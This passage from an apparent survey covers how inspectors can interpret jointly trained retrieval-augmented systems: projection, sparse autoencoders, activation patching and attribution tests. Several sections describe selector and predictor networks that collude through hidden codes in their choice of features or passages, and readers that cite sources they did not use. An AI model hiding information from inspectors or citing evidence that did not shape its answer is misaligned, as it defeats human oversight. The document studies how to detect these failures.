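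Projection can also help diagnose failures. DPR missed the right passage for "Where was Michael Jack born?", and "michael" was missing from the top of that passage's list even though it is in the passage's title. Ram and colleagues call such cases token amnesia. When they added information about the literal words back into the embeddings, the MPNet retriever's average score on BEIR, a collection of search tests, rose from 43.1% to 44.1%. This is some evidence that the lists reflect something the ranking depends on. They are still an interpretation, though, because DPR doesn't use BERT's head to compute its score.

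Ram and colleagues tested only retrievers trained on pairs of matching texts, without feedback from a reader. Some of their findings should carry over to RAG, which keeps DPR's document encoder unchanged and trains only the query encoder, so only the word lists for questions would differ. *CLaRa* (2025) applies projection to a query encoder trained end to end with the reader. In one example, the resulting words include "NFL" and "Oklahoma", which are not in the question. Projection can therefore give readable words for a jointly trained encoder, but one example doesn't show how joint training changed the encoder. Showing that would require projecting the same questions before and after training.

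### Embeddings with one position per word

Another approach is to build the retriever so that its embeddings need no translation. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, describe how SPLADE, a retriever from 2021, does this. It keeps BERT's prediction head and gives each text an embedding with one position for every word in the vocabulary:

$$w_j(x)=\max_i\,\log\big(1+\text{ReLU}(\text{MLM}(h_i)_j)\big)$$

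In this formula, $h_i$ is the network's internal state at position *i* of the text, and MLM is the prediction head, which rates how well word *j* fits there. ReLU replaces negative ratings with zero, the logarithm shrinks large ones, and the maximum keeps the best rating anywhere in the text. Training pushes most of the weights to zero, so these embeddings are called sparse. A passage's score is again an inner product, but each product in the sum now corresponds to a word.

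The passage "Sauron is the main bad guy" scored zero under BM25 for the query "villain lord rings". A retriever like SPLADE could give the passage a weight of 1.1 for "villain", even though the passage doesn't contain that word. If the query's weight for "villain" is 1.5, the word adds 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65 to the score. As with BM25, an inspector can list exactly how much each word contributes to the score. The list doesn't show why the network associated the passage with "villain", although the reason is easy to guess here.

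SiDR also uses embeddings of this kind, with 30,522 positions. R3 therefore combines training on the reader's success with a score that an inspector can break down by word. Zhou and Chen mention interpretability as a benefit of SiDR's sparse embeddings, but they evaluate R3 on accuracy, compute and transfer to other readers. Comparing the word weights before and after training on PubHealth could show what the retriever had learned from Llama 3 8B, and would need no new tools. The position labels would need checking, since a network can learn to use the position for "study" to signal, say, a style of writing. R3's training discourages this by also matching each embedding with a plain list of the words in its partner text.

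### Sparse autoencoders

Most embedding retrievers don't have one position per word. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover readable parts from their embeddings afterwards. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding *h* as a much longer list *z*, in which nearly all numbers are zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. A common version of its training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

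where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt embedding and the other term penalises large or numerous entries in *z*. Each position in *z* is called a feature. Researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and look for what those texts have in common.

Clavié and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on three frozen retrievers, including a version of Contriever, Atlas's starting point. They used a language model to sort the features into types and checked 500 of them by hand. About a third responded to a particular word, such as "bridge", a tenth to a narrow idea, such as buying and purchasing, and the rest to a broad topic, such as archaeology. Then they ran BM25 with features in place of words. Contriever's average score on BEIR rose from 0.415 to 0.474, while plain BERT reached 0.245 with the same treatment. The useful features therefore seem to come largely from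 retrieval training.

The improvement also limits what the features can explain. On LIMIT, a test designed to expose the weaknesses of single-embedding retrievers, Contriever found 2.7% of the right passages in its top 20, while BM25 over its features found 51%. The autoencoder takes as input the network's states for individual words before Contriever averages them into one embedding, and BM25 combines the features differently from an inner product. The features describe information in the network, but Contriever's own ranking evidently leaves much of it unused, so an inspector can't assume that a readable feature affected the ranking.

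Other work ties its explanations more closely to the retriever's own scores. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024) trains the autoencoder to preserve both the embeddings and the scores between questions and passages, and uses the features to steer retrieval. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) uses features to interpret the results of the retriever SimLM. It also tests how well retrieval works with the rebuilt embeddings, since the explanation leaves out anything lost in rebuilding.

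Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, go further and test whether the features they name affect the score. They explain a match by listing the features active in both the query and the passage, each with a short description. They also train small networks to estimate what the passage's embedding would be if someone had summarised the passage, stated its purpose or turned it into questions and answers. Features active in any of these estimated embeddings count as well. For a question about Marx's account of profit, a plain autoencoder offered descriptions such as "Detailed explanations of concepts", while *Xetrieval*'s list included the far more informative "Surplus value and capitalist profit". But that feature was active only in the estimated embeddings, not in the passage's original one.

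To check such lists, Cai and colleagues removed the shared features' directions from the original passage embedding and recomputed the score. Similarity to the query fell on all seven datasets, by more on average than with the plain autoencoder's features. When they kept only those directions, similarity rose. Removing the same passage's other features had the opposite effect overall. Part of this is expected, since the method selects features that are also active in the query, and removing them should make the texts less similar. The comparison with the plain autoencoder is stronger evidence because it uses equal numbers of features, but it tests whole sets of features and doesn't confirm each description separately.

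All of these experiments used frozen retrievers trained without a reader's feedback. Atlas would be an obvious next case, but an autoencoder fits the network it was trained on. Once joint training had changed the embeddings, an inspector would either apply the old autoencoder to them or train a new one, whose features may not match the old ones.

### Interventions inside the retriever

Activation patching is a way to find the part of a network that produces an effect. *MechIR* (2025), a software toolkit for this, starts with two versions of a passage. One might have a query word added at the end, while the other has neutral padding there to keep the lengths equal. The retriever processes both versions, then processes the padded one again with one component's output replaced by its output from the other version. Suppose the score is 70 with padding and 74 with the added word. If replacing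 one component's output raises the padded version's score to 73, that component can account for three quarters of the effect.

*Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) introduced the method to neural retrieval. It found attention heads, small components that move information between words, that track how often a query word occurs in a passage. The retriever had learned something similar to BM25's explicit term for this frequency without being given the formula. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) traces how such signals travel through a reranker that reads the query and passage together, and describes the reranker's computation as a semantic variant of BM25.

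Patching gives causal evidence about the retriever's score, which a list of projected words cannot do. But an inspector has to decide in advance what to change in the text. Word counts are an easy choice because search researchers have long known that they matter. There is no ready-made test for a preference learned from one particular reader, such as the preference R3 seems to have learned on PubHealth. The published experiments examine ordinary retrieval models. Nothing in the method rules out applying it to a jointly trained one, but the inspector would first have to guess what the retriever had learned from its reader.

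## Can the choice of passage carry the answer by itself?

Joint training can also let the retriever convey an answer through its choice of passage, whereas the explanations so far have considered only the effect of the passage's text. If the retriever's computation already favors an answer, it can fetch a passage that the reader has learned to associate with that answer, whatever the passage is about. Someone who inspected the passage would then learn nothing about why the reader answered as it did. Researchers have shown that this can happen in smaller systems with a similar two-part design.

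### A digit classifier that needed one pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that are supposed to make classifiers explain themselves. A network called the selector looks at a whole input, such as an image, and picks a few features, such as pixels. Another network, the predictor, sees only those features and names the class. The selected features serve as the explanation, since the predictor had nothing else to go on. In several popular methods, the two networks train together to maximise

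$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda R(s)\big]$$

Here *s* records which features the selector picked, m(x,s) is the input with the other features hidden, and R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of features picked. The objective rewards correct predictions from few features, but it doesn't require the predictor to use the features' contents.

One of these methods, L2X, learned to classify handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels. With one selected pixel per image, it got 96.0% of the test digits right, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary classifier that saw the whole image. The pixel's position conveyed the answer, since the brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits. The selector recognised the digit from the full image and picked a pixel whose position stood for it, and the predictor had learned which position went with which digit.

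Jethani and colleagues prove that the objective favors encoding the answer in the choice of features. Their Lemma 1 covers cases where the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes. The optimal solution then never selects more than one feature, because the position of one feature is enough to identify the class and each additional feature increases the penalty. For example, specifying a digit takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and the choice of one pixel out of 784 can convey up to 9.6 bits. A related lemma covers cases where the class is uncertain, in which different selections can represent different class probabilities.

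The lemma describes the best solution to the objective, but training may not find it. INVASE, another joint method, selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation.

### Features that steer the decision and then disappear

Joint training can also leave an important feature out of the explanation. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. Heart imaging may help most when troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, and a chest X-ray may help more when it is normal. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the scan, then pass on only that scan. The predictor can infer from the type of scan whether the level was abnormal, so troponin appears in no explanation even though it mattered for every patient.

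They prove in their Lemma 2 that omitting such features scores better on the joint objective whenever each branch of the decision uses a different set of the other features. They tested this on artificial data with 11 features, one of which only determined which of the others mattered. Three joint methods selected that feature between 24% and 62% of the time, although it was relevant to every example. By the lemma, a perfectly optimised joint method would never have selected it.

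### Judging a selection with an independent predictor

Jethani and colleagues test whether selected features are informative in themselves by judging them with a predictor that has never trained with the selector. Their test, EVAL-X, trains this predictor on inputs in which each feature has a one-half chance of being hidden. Because the pattern of hidden features is random, it carries no information about the class, and the predictor has to learn from the contents of the visible features. After training, the predictor receives the features that the selector chose.

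| Method | What its predictor trained on | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | The selector's choices | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | The selector's choices | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | The selector's choices | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | Random selections | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. Its predictor learns only from random selections, as in EVAL-X, so it cannot learn a code from the selector. BASE-X is a control with the same optimisation method and penalty as REAL-X, but it trains the selector and predictor together. The 30-point difference between REAL-X and BASE-X under EVAL-X therefore comes mostly from joint training.

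A new judging predictor would learn the same code if it were trained on the selector's own choices, and would face unfamiliar inputs if it were trained on complete images. EVAL-X avoids the first problem and reduces the second by training on images in which a coin flip decides whether each pixel is visible. With 784 pixels, however, this nearly always leaves between 340 and 440 visible. EVAL-X will practically never have trained on an image with one visible pixel, so some of the fall in L2X's score could come from unfamiliar input. With the 11 artificial features, Jethani and colleagues could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than those models, but the results followed broadly the same pattern.

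They also asked two radiologists to rank the methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays, some of which showed an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the joint methods averaged between 2.29 and 3.57. The joint methods' own predictors classified at least 73% of the X-rays correctly. Under EVAL-X, accuracy fell to between 52% and 54%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

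### Codes and hidden decisions in text

Language researchers had found similar problems earlier. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) introduced a system in which a selector picks a few words from a text and a classifier, trained jointly with it, labels the text from those words alone. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) points out that the selector could pick the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one, letting the classifier label every text correctly. The selector could also signal the label with commas and full stops, which *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes as the two parts colluding.

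These codes are hypothetical, but the 2019 experiments found something like one in practice. The 2016 system was trained on reviews of how beers look, with a strong penalty on long selections. One review praised a dark beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", but the system selected "dark-brown/black color". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the selector could have used some colours to signal good reviews and others to signal bad ones. The system's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full reviews. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* calls this only a clue, which seems right, because drinkers may actually prefer some colours.

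Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for such codes by training a new classifier to predict a system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For film reviews, it predicted the 2016 system's decision correctly 69.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. They also tested FRESH, whose selector and predictor are trained one after the other. For FRESH, the classifier was correct 54.2% of the time on film reviews and 35.4% of the time on a set of news topics where chance is 25%. Separate training therefore reduced the signal without removing it. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove the predictor used the positions. Positions might also carry information without being a code, for example if people who dislike a film tend to say so at the end.

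Jacovi and Goldberg describe another failure, which needs no code. Their invented review reads: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose a selector has learned that reviews mentioning Iran tend to be negative. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes on the word "disappointed", because it was trained to imitate the words people give as reasons. Given "disappointed", the predictor also classifies the review as negative. The explanation looks sensible, and the predictor did use it, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

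Joint training can also get stuck on poor evidence without any hidden message. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, explain this with a text of two sentences, of which sentence 1 is more informative. If the selector happens to start with sentence 2, the predictor learns to use only sentence 2 and does badly with sentence 1. The selector then has no reason to switch. They give these example payoffs, where higher is better:

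| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

Both networks would do better at −1, but from −2 any change by one alone makes the result much worse. Yu and colleagues call this interlocking. They prove that, if the predictor always adapts fully to the selector, the loss is a concave function of the selector's probabilities, so training can settle at extreme choices that are not the best.

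### Remedies, and what they leave open

The remedies are mostly designed to make a code useless or hard to learn. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network that is trained to classify the text from the words the selector left out, and it penalises the selector when that network succeeds. On the beer reviews, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.4%, and the selected words for the dark beer became "huge tan" and "thick lacing". Yu and colleagues' A2R adds a predictor that receives all the text, weighted by attention, so that sentences the selector leaves out still influence training. *FR* (2022) makes the selector and the predictor share one encoder.

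*Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) fills in the hidden features with several sampled, plausible values. This makes it harder for the predictor to detect which features the selector chose, and it led to more reasonable selections in the paper's experiments.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, argue that REAL-X reduces but does not solve the problem, which they call leakage. By their definition, a method avoids leakage exactly when the probability of a selection depends only on the values of the selected features, and not on the class or the features left out. In one example, two features are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the class is their sum.

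| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | What the selector passes on | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Feature 1 is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Feature 2 is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Feature 2 is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each selection here occurs for only one row, so the predictor is always right, even though one part of a sum shouldn't be enough to determine the sum. The SUWR method uncovers features step by step. Each step uses only the values already uncovered, and an uncovered feature can't be hidden again. A feature that stays hidden therefore can't have influenced the selection.

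*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reviews several of these methods and notes that recent experiments still found poor selections when the networks were pre-trained language models.

### A fact-checker with two passages

The same thing could in principle happen in retrieval. Suppose a system labels claims as true or false using two passages, A about the climate of Lisbon and B about the history of buttons. The retriever fetches A for every true claim and B for every false one, and the reader answers "true" when it is given A and "false" when it is given B. Every verdict is correct even though neither passage is relevant to the claims.

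REALM's training objective would reward a retriever for conveying the answer through its choice of passage. Suppose the retriever initially gives passages A and B a probability of 0.5 each for every claim, and the reader answers "true" with probability 0.6 after A and 0.4 after B, whatever the claim. For a true claim, the average chance of the right verdict is 0.5, so A's weight is (0.6/0.5 − 1) × 0.5 = +0.1 and B's is −0.1. For a false claim, the signs are reversed. If the query encoder can tell true claims from false ones at all, training pushes it towards sending A for true claims and B for false ones. The reader then sees A mostly with true claims and becomes more likely to answer "true" after A, which makes the next weights larger.

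Choosing one of REALM's 13 million passages can convey up to log₂ 13,000,000 ≈ 23.6 bits, more than enough for a true-or-false verdict, which takes only one bit. An inspector would soon notice a code that used the same two passages every time, one for each verdict. But a code could also assign half of all the passages to "true" and the other half to "false", based on a feature that a person wouldn't look for. Each claim could then get a different passage, possibly even one on its own topic.

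### How far the analogy holds

The biggest difference is that the reader also sees the question. In the digit classifier, the selector saw 784 pixels and the predictor saw one, so the selector could convey the rest of the information only by encoding it in its choice of pixel. A reader that has the full claim doesn't need the retriever to describe it. By Oosterhuis and colleagues' definition, a retriever might not leak at all, because if the store is fixed and the search always gives the same result for the same question, the choice of passage adds no information to the question. But their definition concerns information, and a reader also has limited knowledge and computing power. The query encoder has its own weights and may have learned which claims are usually true when the reader has not. Signaling this through the choice of passage would then still improve the score.

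Readers also start from language models that have already learned to use text. A passage that states the answer can therefore help from the first training step, whereas a code helps only after the retriever and reader have both learned it. This should favour choosing passages for their content, especially if the retriever also starts out finding passages on the right topic. It doesn't guarantee that outcome, because pre-trained models still made poor selections in the rationale studies.

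The passages also limit what the retriever can signal through its choice. Training can't rewrite their text, and each passage is a candidate for many different questions. If passage A had to stand for "true" in general, the query encoder would have to move the embeddings of all true claims close to A and away from passages about their own topics. That would make retrieval worse wherever the reader needs a fact. In RAG, the passage embeddings are fixed too, so the retriever would have to build its code from embeddings that DPR trained for matching questions to passages.

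How much these limits matter depends on the kind of answer. A question such as who sang a certain song has many thousands of possible answers, and the easiest way for the retriever to signal "Bing Crosby" is to fetch a passage that names him. Codes are a more realistic concern for fact-checking and other tasks with two or three labels, where the retriever can use one small tendency that the reader has learned to signal the answer for half of all the examples.

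A frozen reader can't learn a new code, which rules out the two-passage scheme for methods such as R3. The retriever can still exploit the reader's existing tendencies, for example if a certain style of passage makes the reader more likely to answer "true". This could explain why R3's improvement from training did not carry over to other readers on PubHealth, but so could ordinary differences in which evidence helps which model. Giving the selector more information during training could raise the risk. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* warns that a selector that receives the predicted label as input can encode it more easily. Cao and colleagues' helper retriever is in a similar position because it receives the correct answer during training, although their acceptance test favours passages to which the ordinary retriever also gives a high probability.

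### REALM with its parts exchanged

None of these studies demonstrates such signalling in a full-size retrieval system. Their selectors chose among pixels, words or a handful of sentences. The 28% of Atlas's passages that didn't obviously help with exam questions might be signalling, but they could just as well be ordinary retrieval failures. REALM provides more direct evidence, most of it against signalling.

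In 2020, Guu and colleagues tested whether joint pre-training had improved the retriever, the reader or both. They reset one part at a time to its state before joint pre-training, left the other unchanged, and fine-tuned each combination on Natural Questions.

| Retriever | Reader | Answer among the top 5 passages, before fine-tuning | Questions answered correctly, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
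| Jointly pre-trained | Jointly pre-trained | 38.5% | 38.2% |
| Jointly pre-trained | Reset | 38.5% | 37.4% |
| Reset | Jointly pre-trained | 13.9% | 35.3% |
| Reset | Reset | 13.9% | 31.3% |

Joint pre-training added 6.9 points. The trained retriever kept 6.1 of them when paired with a reset reader, and the trained reader kept 4.0 when paired with a reset retriever. This suggests that the two parts did not rely mainly on a private code, because each would then have helped little without the other. In Song and colleagues' later experiment, the jointly trained reader also kept most of its improvement when they put the original reranker back.

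The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Guu and colleagues fine-tuned every combination afterwards. They trained the reset reader on tens of thousands of questions, with passages from the retriever it was supposed to test. Jethani and colleagues warn against retraining a predictor on the selector's own choices, because the new predictor could learn the code. The query encoder also kept training, so the retriever and reader could adapt to each other.

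The retrieval figures don't have this problem. Guu and colleagues measured them before fine-tuning and without any reader, by checking whether the answer appeared in the retrieved passages. Joint pre-training raised the share of questions with the answer in those passages from 13.9% to 38.5%, so the retriever had become much better at finding the right content. A code is still possible in the remaining cases, and Natural Questions, with its thousands of different answers, is the kind of task where a code is least likely. The result may not hold for a system trained to give true-or-false verdicts without REALM's precautions, such as hiding names and dates.

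### What an independent reader could test

An inspector could adapt EVAL-X to retrieval by training an independent reader on passages picked by another method, such as BM25 or a random draw from each question's top 100, and never on passages picked by the retriever under examination. The inspector would then give both this reader and the retriever's own reader the retriever's passages and compare their accuracy. Because the two readers can differ in ability, the inspector would also need to compare them on BM25's passages as a baseline. If both do equally well with BM25's passages, but only the retriever's own reader does well with the trained retriever's, something other than generally useful content is probably helping that reader.

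Even then, the cause might be harmless, since one reader may cope better with long or technical passages than another. To narrow it down, the inspector could adapt Jacovi and Goldberg's position test and train a small classifier to predict the verdict from the retrieved passage without the claim. Some success would be normal, because a passage that debunks a rumour will mostly be retrieved for false claims. But if the classifier did much better with the trained retriever's passages than with BM25's, the choice of passage would be carrying information about the verdict. The inspector could then paraphrase the passages to see whether the reader depends on their facts or their exact wording.

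These tests can detect a code, but they would miss a dominant selector. Suppose the query encoder has learned that claims about a certain company are usually false, and it fetches the most critical passage it can find for any such claim. The passage is on topic and supports the verdict, and an independent reader would draw the same conclusion from it. Jacovi and Goldberg avoid this problem in text classification by having the predictor decide from the full text before anything selects the evidence. A retrieval system can't work in that order, because no reader can go through 13 million passages first. The inspector would have to search the store by other means for passages that support the claim, and check whether the retriever failed to return them.

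## Can the influence of a retrieved passage on the output be traced?

An inspector can measure how strongly an output depends on a retrieved passage, but different methods measure different kinds of dependence and sometimes give conflicting results for the same passage. Most methods test only how the reader uses the passages the retriever has chosen, so they are as easy to run on a jointly trained system as on one with a fixed retriever. Joint training mainly affects what an inspector can conclude from the results.

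### Posterior shares

The cheapest method needs no extra runs of the reader, but it only applies to systems such as REALM and RAG, in which the output's probability is a weighted average over passages. Each passage adds one product to that average, and dividing the product by the total gives the passage's posterior share:

$$p(z\mid x,y)=\frac{p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z,x)}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid x)\,p(y\mid z',x)}$$

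In the three-passage example, the products were 0.05, 0.18 and 0.04, and the total was 0.27.

| Passage | Retriever's probability | Posterior share | Chance of the right output without this passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.667 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.148 | 0.29 |

The retriever gave A the most weight, but two thirds of the output's probability came through B. The last column assumes that when one passage is removed, the other two keep their relative weights. Removing A would raise the probability of the right output from 0.27 to 0.44, even though A contributes 18.5% of the original probability. As with kNN-LM's exact split, a share of the total differs from the effect of removal.

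Posterior shares also can't show that a reader is ignoring its passages. If the reader gave the right output a probability of 0.9 with any of the three, the shares would equal the retriever's probabilities, and half of the answer would seem to come from A. REALM's null document helps somewhat, because it receives a share alongside the passages. The shares also partly reflect the retriever's confidence. If the retriever had given the three passages equal probabilities, the shares in the original example would be 0.11 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.22 for C, putting C above A.

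RAG-Token allows a separate calculation for each token, which Lewis and colleagues used to trace the influence of passages through the Hemingway clue. But most current reader models process all the passages in one prompt, so they don't compute a separate product for each passage that could be divided to find its share.

### Attention weights

A reader that processes its passages together still computes attention weights as it generates text, and an inspector with access to those weights can sum them for each passage. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses such a sum, averaged over all the reader's layers, as one of the baselines for its own method.

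A plain sum of attention weights ignores the size of the vectors they multiply. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2. The first token's weight is three times as large, but it contributes a vector of length 0.06, compared with 0.4 for the second. Izacard and colleagues corrected for this when they trained Atlas's retriever on the reader's attention, and the correction gave slightly better results. But they tested it as a training signal, and that doesn't establish that it finds the passages that caused an output.

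Scaling by length leaves other problems. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel each other, and later layers can discard information that earlier ones gathered. When the passages share a single prompt, a token in the fifth passage may carry information that the network copied from the second, so the model can get a fact from the second passage by attending to the fifth. Atlas has less of this problem because it encodes each passage separately before combining them.

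### Removing passages

Leave-one-out tests a passage's effect directly. The inspector removes passage $z_j$ from the set D that the reader received and computes how far the probability of the original output falls:

$$\Delta_j=\log p(y\mid D,x)-\log p(y\mid D\setminus\{z_j\},x)$$

Testing a passage's influence by removing it and rerunning the reader takes one additional run per passage, so the compute needed is small for five passages but large for a hundred sentences tested individually. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the compute by using a smaller model as a stand-in or testing groups of sources before single ones, though these shortcuts lose some faithfulness.

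Like LOOP, the training signal built on the same idea, leave-one-out gives no credit to duplicate passages. ContextCite handles them better because it removes many random combinations. It starts by cutting the context into sources, usually sentences, and keeps or drops each source at random. It then records the probability of the original output and converts it to a logit, log(p/(1−p)), which has no upper or lower limit. After a number of such trials, it fits a linear model:

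$$\text{logit}\,p(y\mid v)\approx b+\sum_j w_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if source j was present and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_j$ becomes the source's score. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most of the weights to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify this by showing that only a few sources usually matter much to a given statement. For a question about Antarctic weather, they needed 32 trials for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98 trials.

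The two invented cases used earlier for Atlas's training signals show how the scores differ. In one, the reader has a 0.8 chance of answering correctly with both A and B, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. In the other, the chance is 0.6 with either passage or both, and 0.1 with neither. Each figure below is the same for A and B, and both columns use the logit scale. The weights assume that ContextCite tries every combination of A and B equally often and uses no LASSO penalty.

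| Case | Effect of removing one passage | ContextCite weight |
|---|---|---|
| A and B help only together | 3.58 | 1.79 |
| A and B each contain the answer | 0 | 1.30 |

ContextCite credits the duplicates by assuming that the effects of passages add up, which they don't here. Its fitted model predicts that removing one duplicate would lower the reader's chance from 0.74 to 0.44, but the actual chance is 0.6 with or without that duplicate. An inspector can detect such errors by comparing the model's predictions with the results of new removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues include such a test in their evaluation.

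If the reader model generates a wrong statement by misinterpreting a passage, both methods can identify that passage. A check for supporting evidence would find nothing, because no passage supports the statement.

### Attribution from the reader's internals

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) describes MIRAGE, a tracing method that uses the reader's internals. It builds on an earlier framework for measuring how much a model relies on its context. MIRAGE identifies output tokens whose predicted probabilities shift when the reader has the retrieved passages, then traces each shift to particular words in those passages. The tracing usually uses gradients, which estimate how much the prediction would respond to a small change in each word's embedding.

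MIRAGE avoids dozens of removals, but it requires the reader's weights, which customers of a closed commercial model don't have. A gradient also describes only small changes. If the answer occurs in two passages, a small change in either may barely affect the prediction. An inspector who traces the shift with a different method may also get a different ranking of the same words.

### Editing a fact

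To find out where a fact in the output came from, an inspector can change it in the retrieved passages and ask the question again. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with six open-weight readers and 800 factual questions for each. They looked for a number, often a year, that appeared in both the reader's answer and the five retrieved passages, and replaced it throughout the passages with a false one. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the new answer contained the false number, and as parametric knowledge if it repeated the original.

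Parametric knowledge accounted for 1.2% of these claims with the smallest Qwen2.5 reader (0.5 billion parameters) and 13.3% with the largest (14 billion). Llama 3.1 8B reached 15.7%. The rates also depend on the edit. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen reader, the rate rose from 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years off to 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A reader that originally used a passage may still reject an absurd edit to it, so a high rate with distant years doesn't prove that the original answer came from the weights.

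Small details in the procedure can also change the result a good deal. At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles, so a reader could still find the year 2016 in the title "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this and dropping questions that contained the number roughly halved the rates. They also discarded 19% to 24% of cases because the answer contained neither number.

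In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter reader repeated the false number but also gave the original number and objected that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages, but the reader's weights clearly influenced them as well, which a label with only two values can't show.

Abbas and colleagues also used the edited questions to test whether other attribution methods' scores could distinguish between claims from passages and claims from parametric knowledge. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random claim of one kind above a random claim of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Methods based on removing or isolating passages averaged between 0.59 and 0.67. On the 7-billion-parameter reader, leave-one-out scored 0.541, and ContextCite scored 0.507 even with 64 trials per claim. They did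 not test MIRAGE.

ContextCite is designed to predict the effects of removing a passage, and it may do that well despite these low scores. Removal takes away the passage's support for every possible answer at once, and the reader may still produce the same answer from another passage or from its weights. Editing the fact instead makes the passage conflict with those other sources, so the answer can agree with only one side.

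The most successful methods compared the reader's prediction at the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. But Abbas and colleagues conclude that even these methods mainly detect what was already stored in the reader's parameters. The 7-billion-parameter reader could produce the number without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases. A reader's ability to produce a fact without passages is therefore weak evidence that it answered from its parameters when it had them.

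### Swapping the whole index

The largest intervention replaces the whole store. Izacard and colleagues did this with Atlas in 2022, using questions whose answers had changed between 2017 and 2020. One question was which football club Theo Walcott plays for; the answer was Arsenal in 2017 and Everton in 2020. They fine-tuned Atlas on 248 questions, using answers from one of the two years and a Wikipedia index from the same year. Then they tested it on 806 other questions with each index, without further training.

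| Answers used in training | Index at test time | Gave the 2017 answer | Gave the 2020 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7% | 1.5% |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1% | 4.2% |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5% | 60.5% |

The answers mostly changed with the index. After Atlas was trained on 2017 answers, switching to the new index cut the share of 2017 answers from 57.7% to 10.2% and raised the share of 2020 answers from 1.5% to 53.1%. Without retrieval, a version of T5, the model Atlas uses as its reader, got only 12.1% of the 2017 answers right. This is strong evidence that a jointly trained system can depend on what its store contains, and it supports Izacard and colleagues' claim that such systems are easy to update.

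The remaining 10.2% is harder to explain. Wikipedia in 2020 still mentioned players' former clubs, so some of the old answers may have come from the new index. But with the same index, Atlas gave only 3.5% of the 2017 answers when trained on 2020 answers, so the difference must come from training. T5 shows a similar pattern without any passages, giving 12.1% of the 2017 answers after training on that year and 4.8% after training on 2020. Parametric knowledge is therefore a plausible explanation, though training on 2017 answers could also have led the retriever or the reader to favour older material.

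Swapping the index measures the influence of the stored passages as a whole. It can't show which passage influenced a particular answer, because the new index changes both the text of the passages and which of them the retriever returns.

### Citations that support and citations that cause

Many systems cite passages in their answers, but a cited passage may not have influenced the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also helped cause the statement. If a reader model answers "Berlin" from its weights and then cites a passage that names Berlin as Germany's capital, the citation is correct but not faithful, which they call post-rationalization.

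Wallat and colleagues tested whether adding words from a model's answer to a passage would lead the model to cite that passage. They had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to cite sources, answer questions from Natural Questions. They then took a short phrase from each answer, added it to a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage had seemed relevant but gone uncited, 55% when the model had cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random document.

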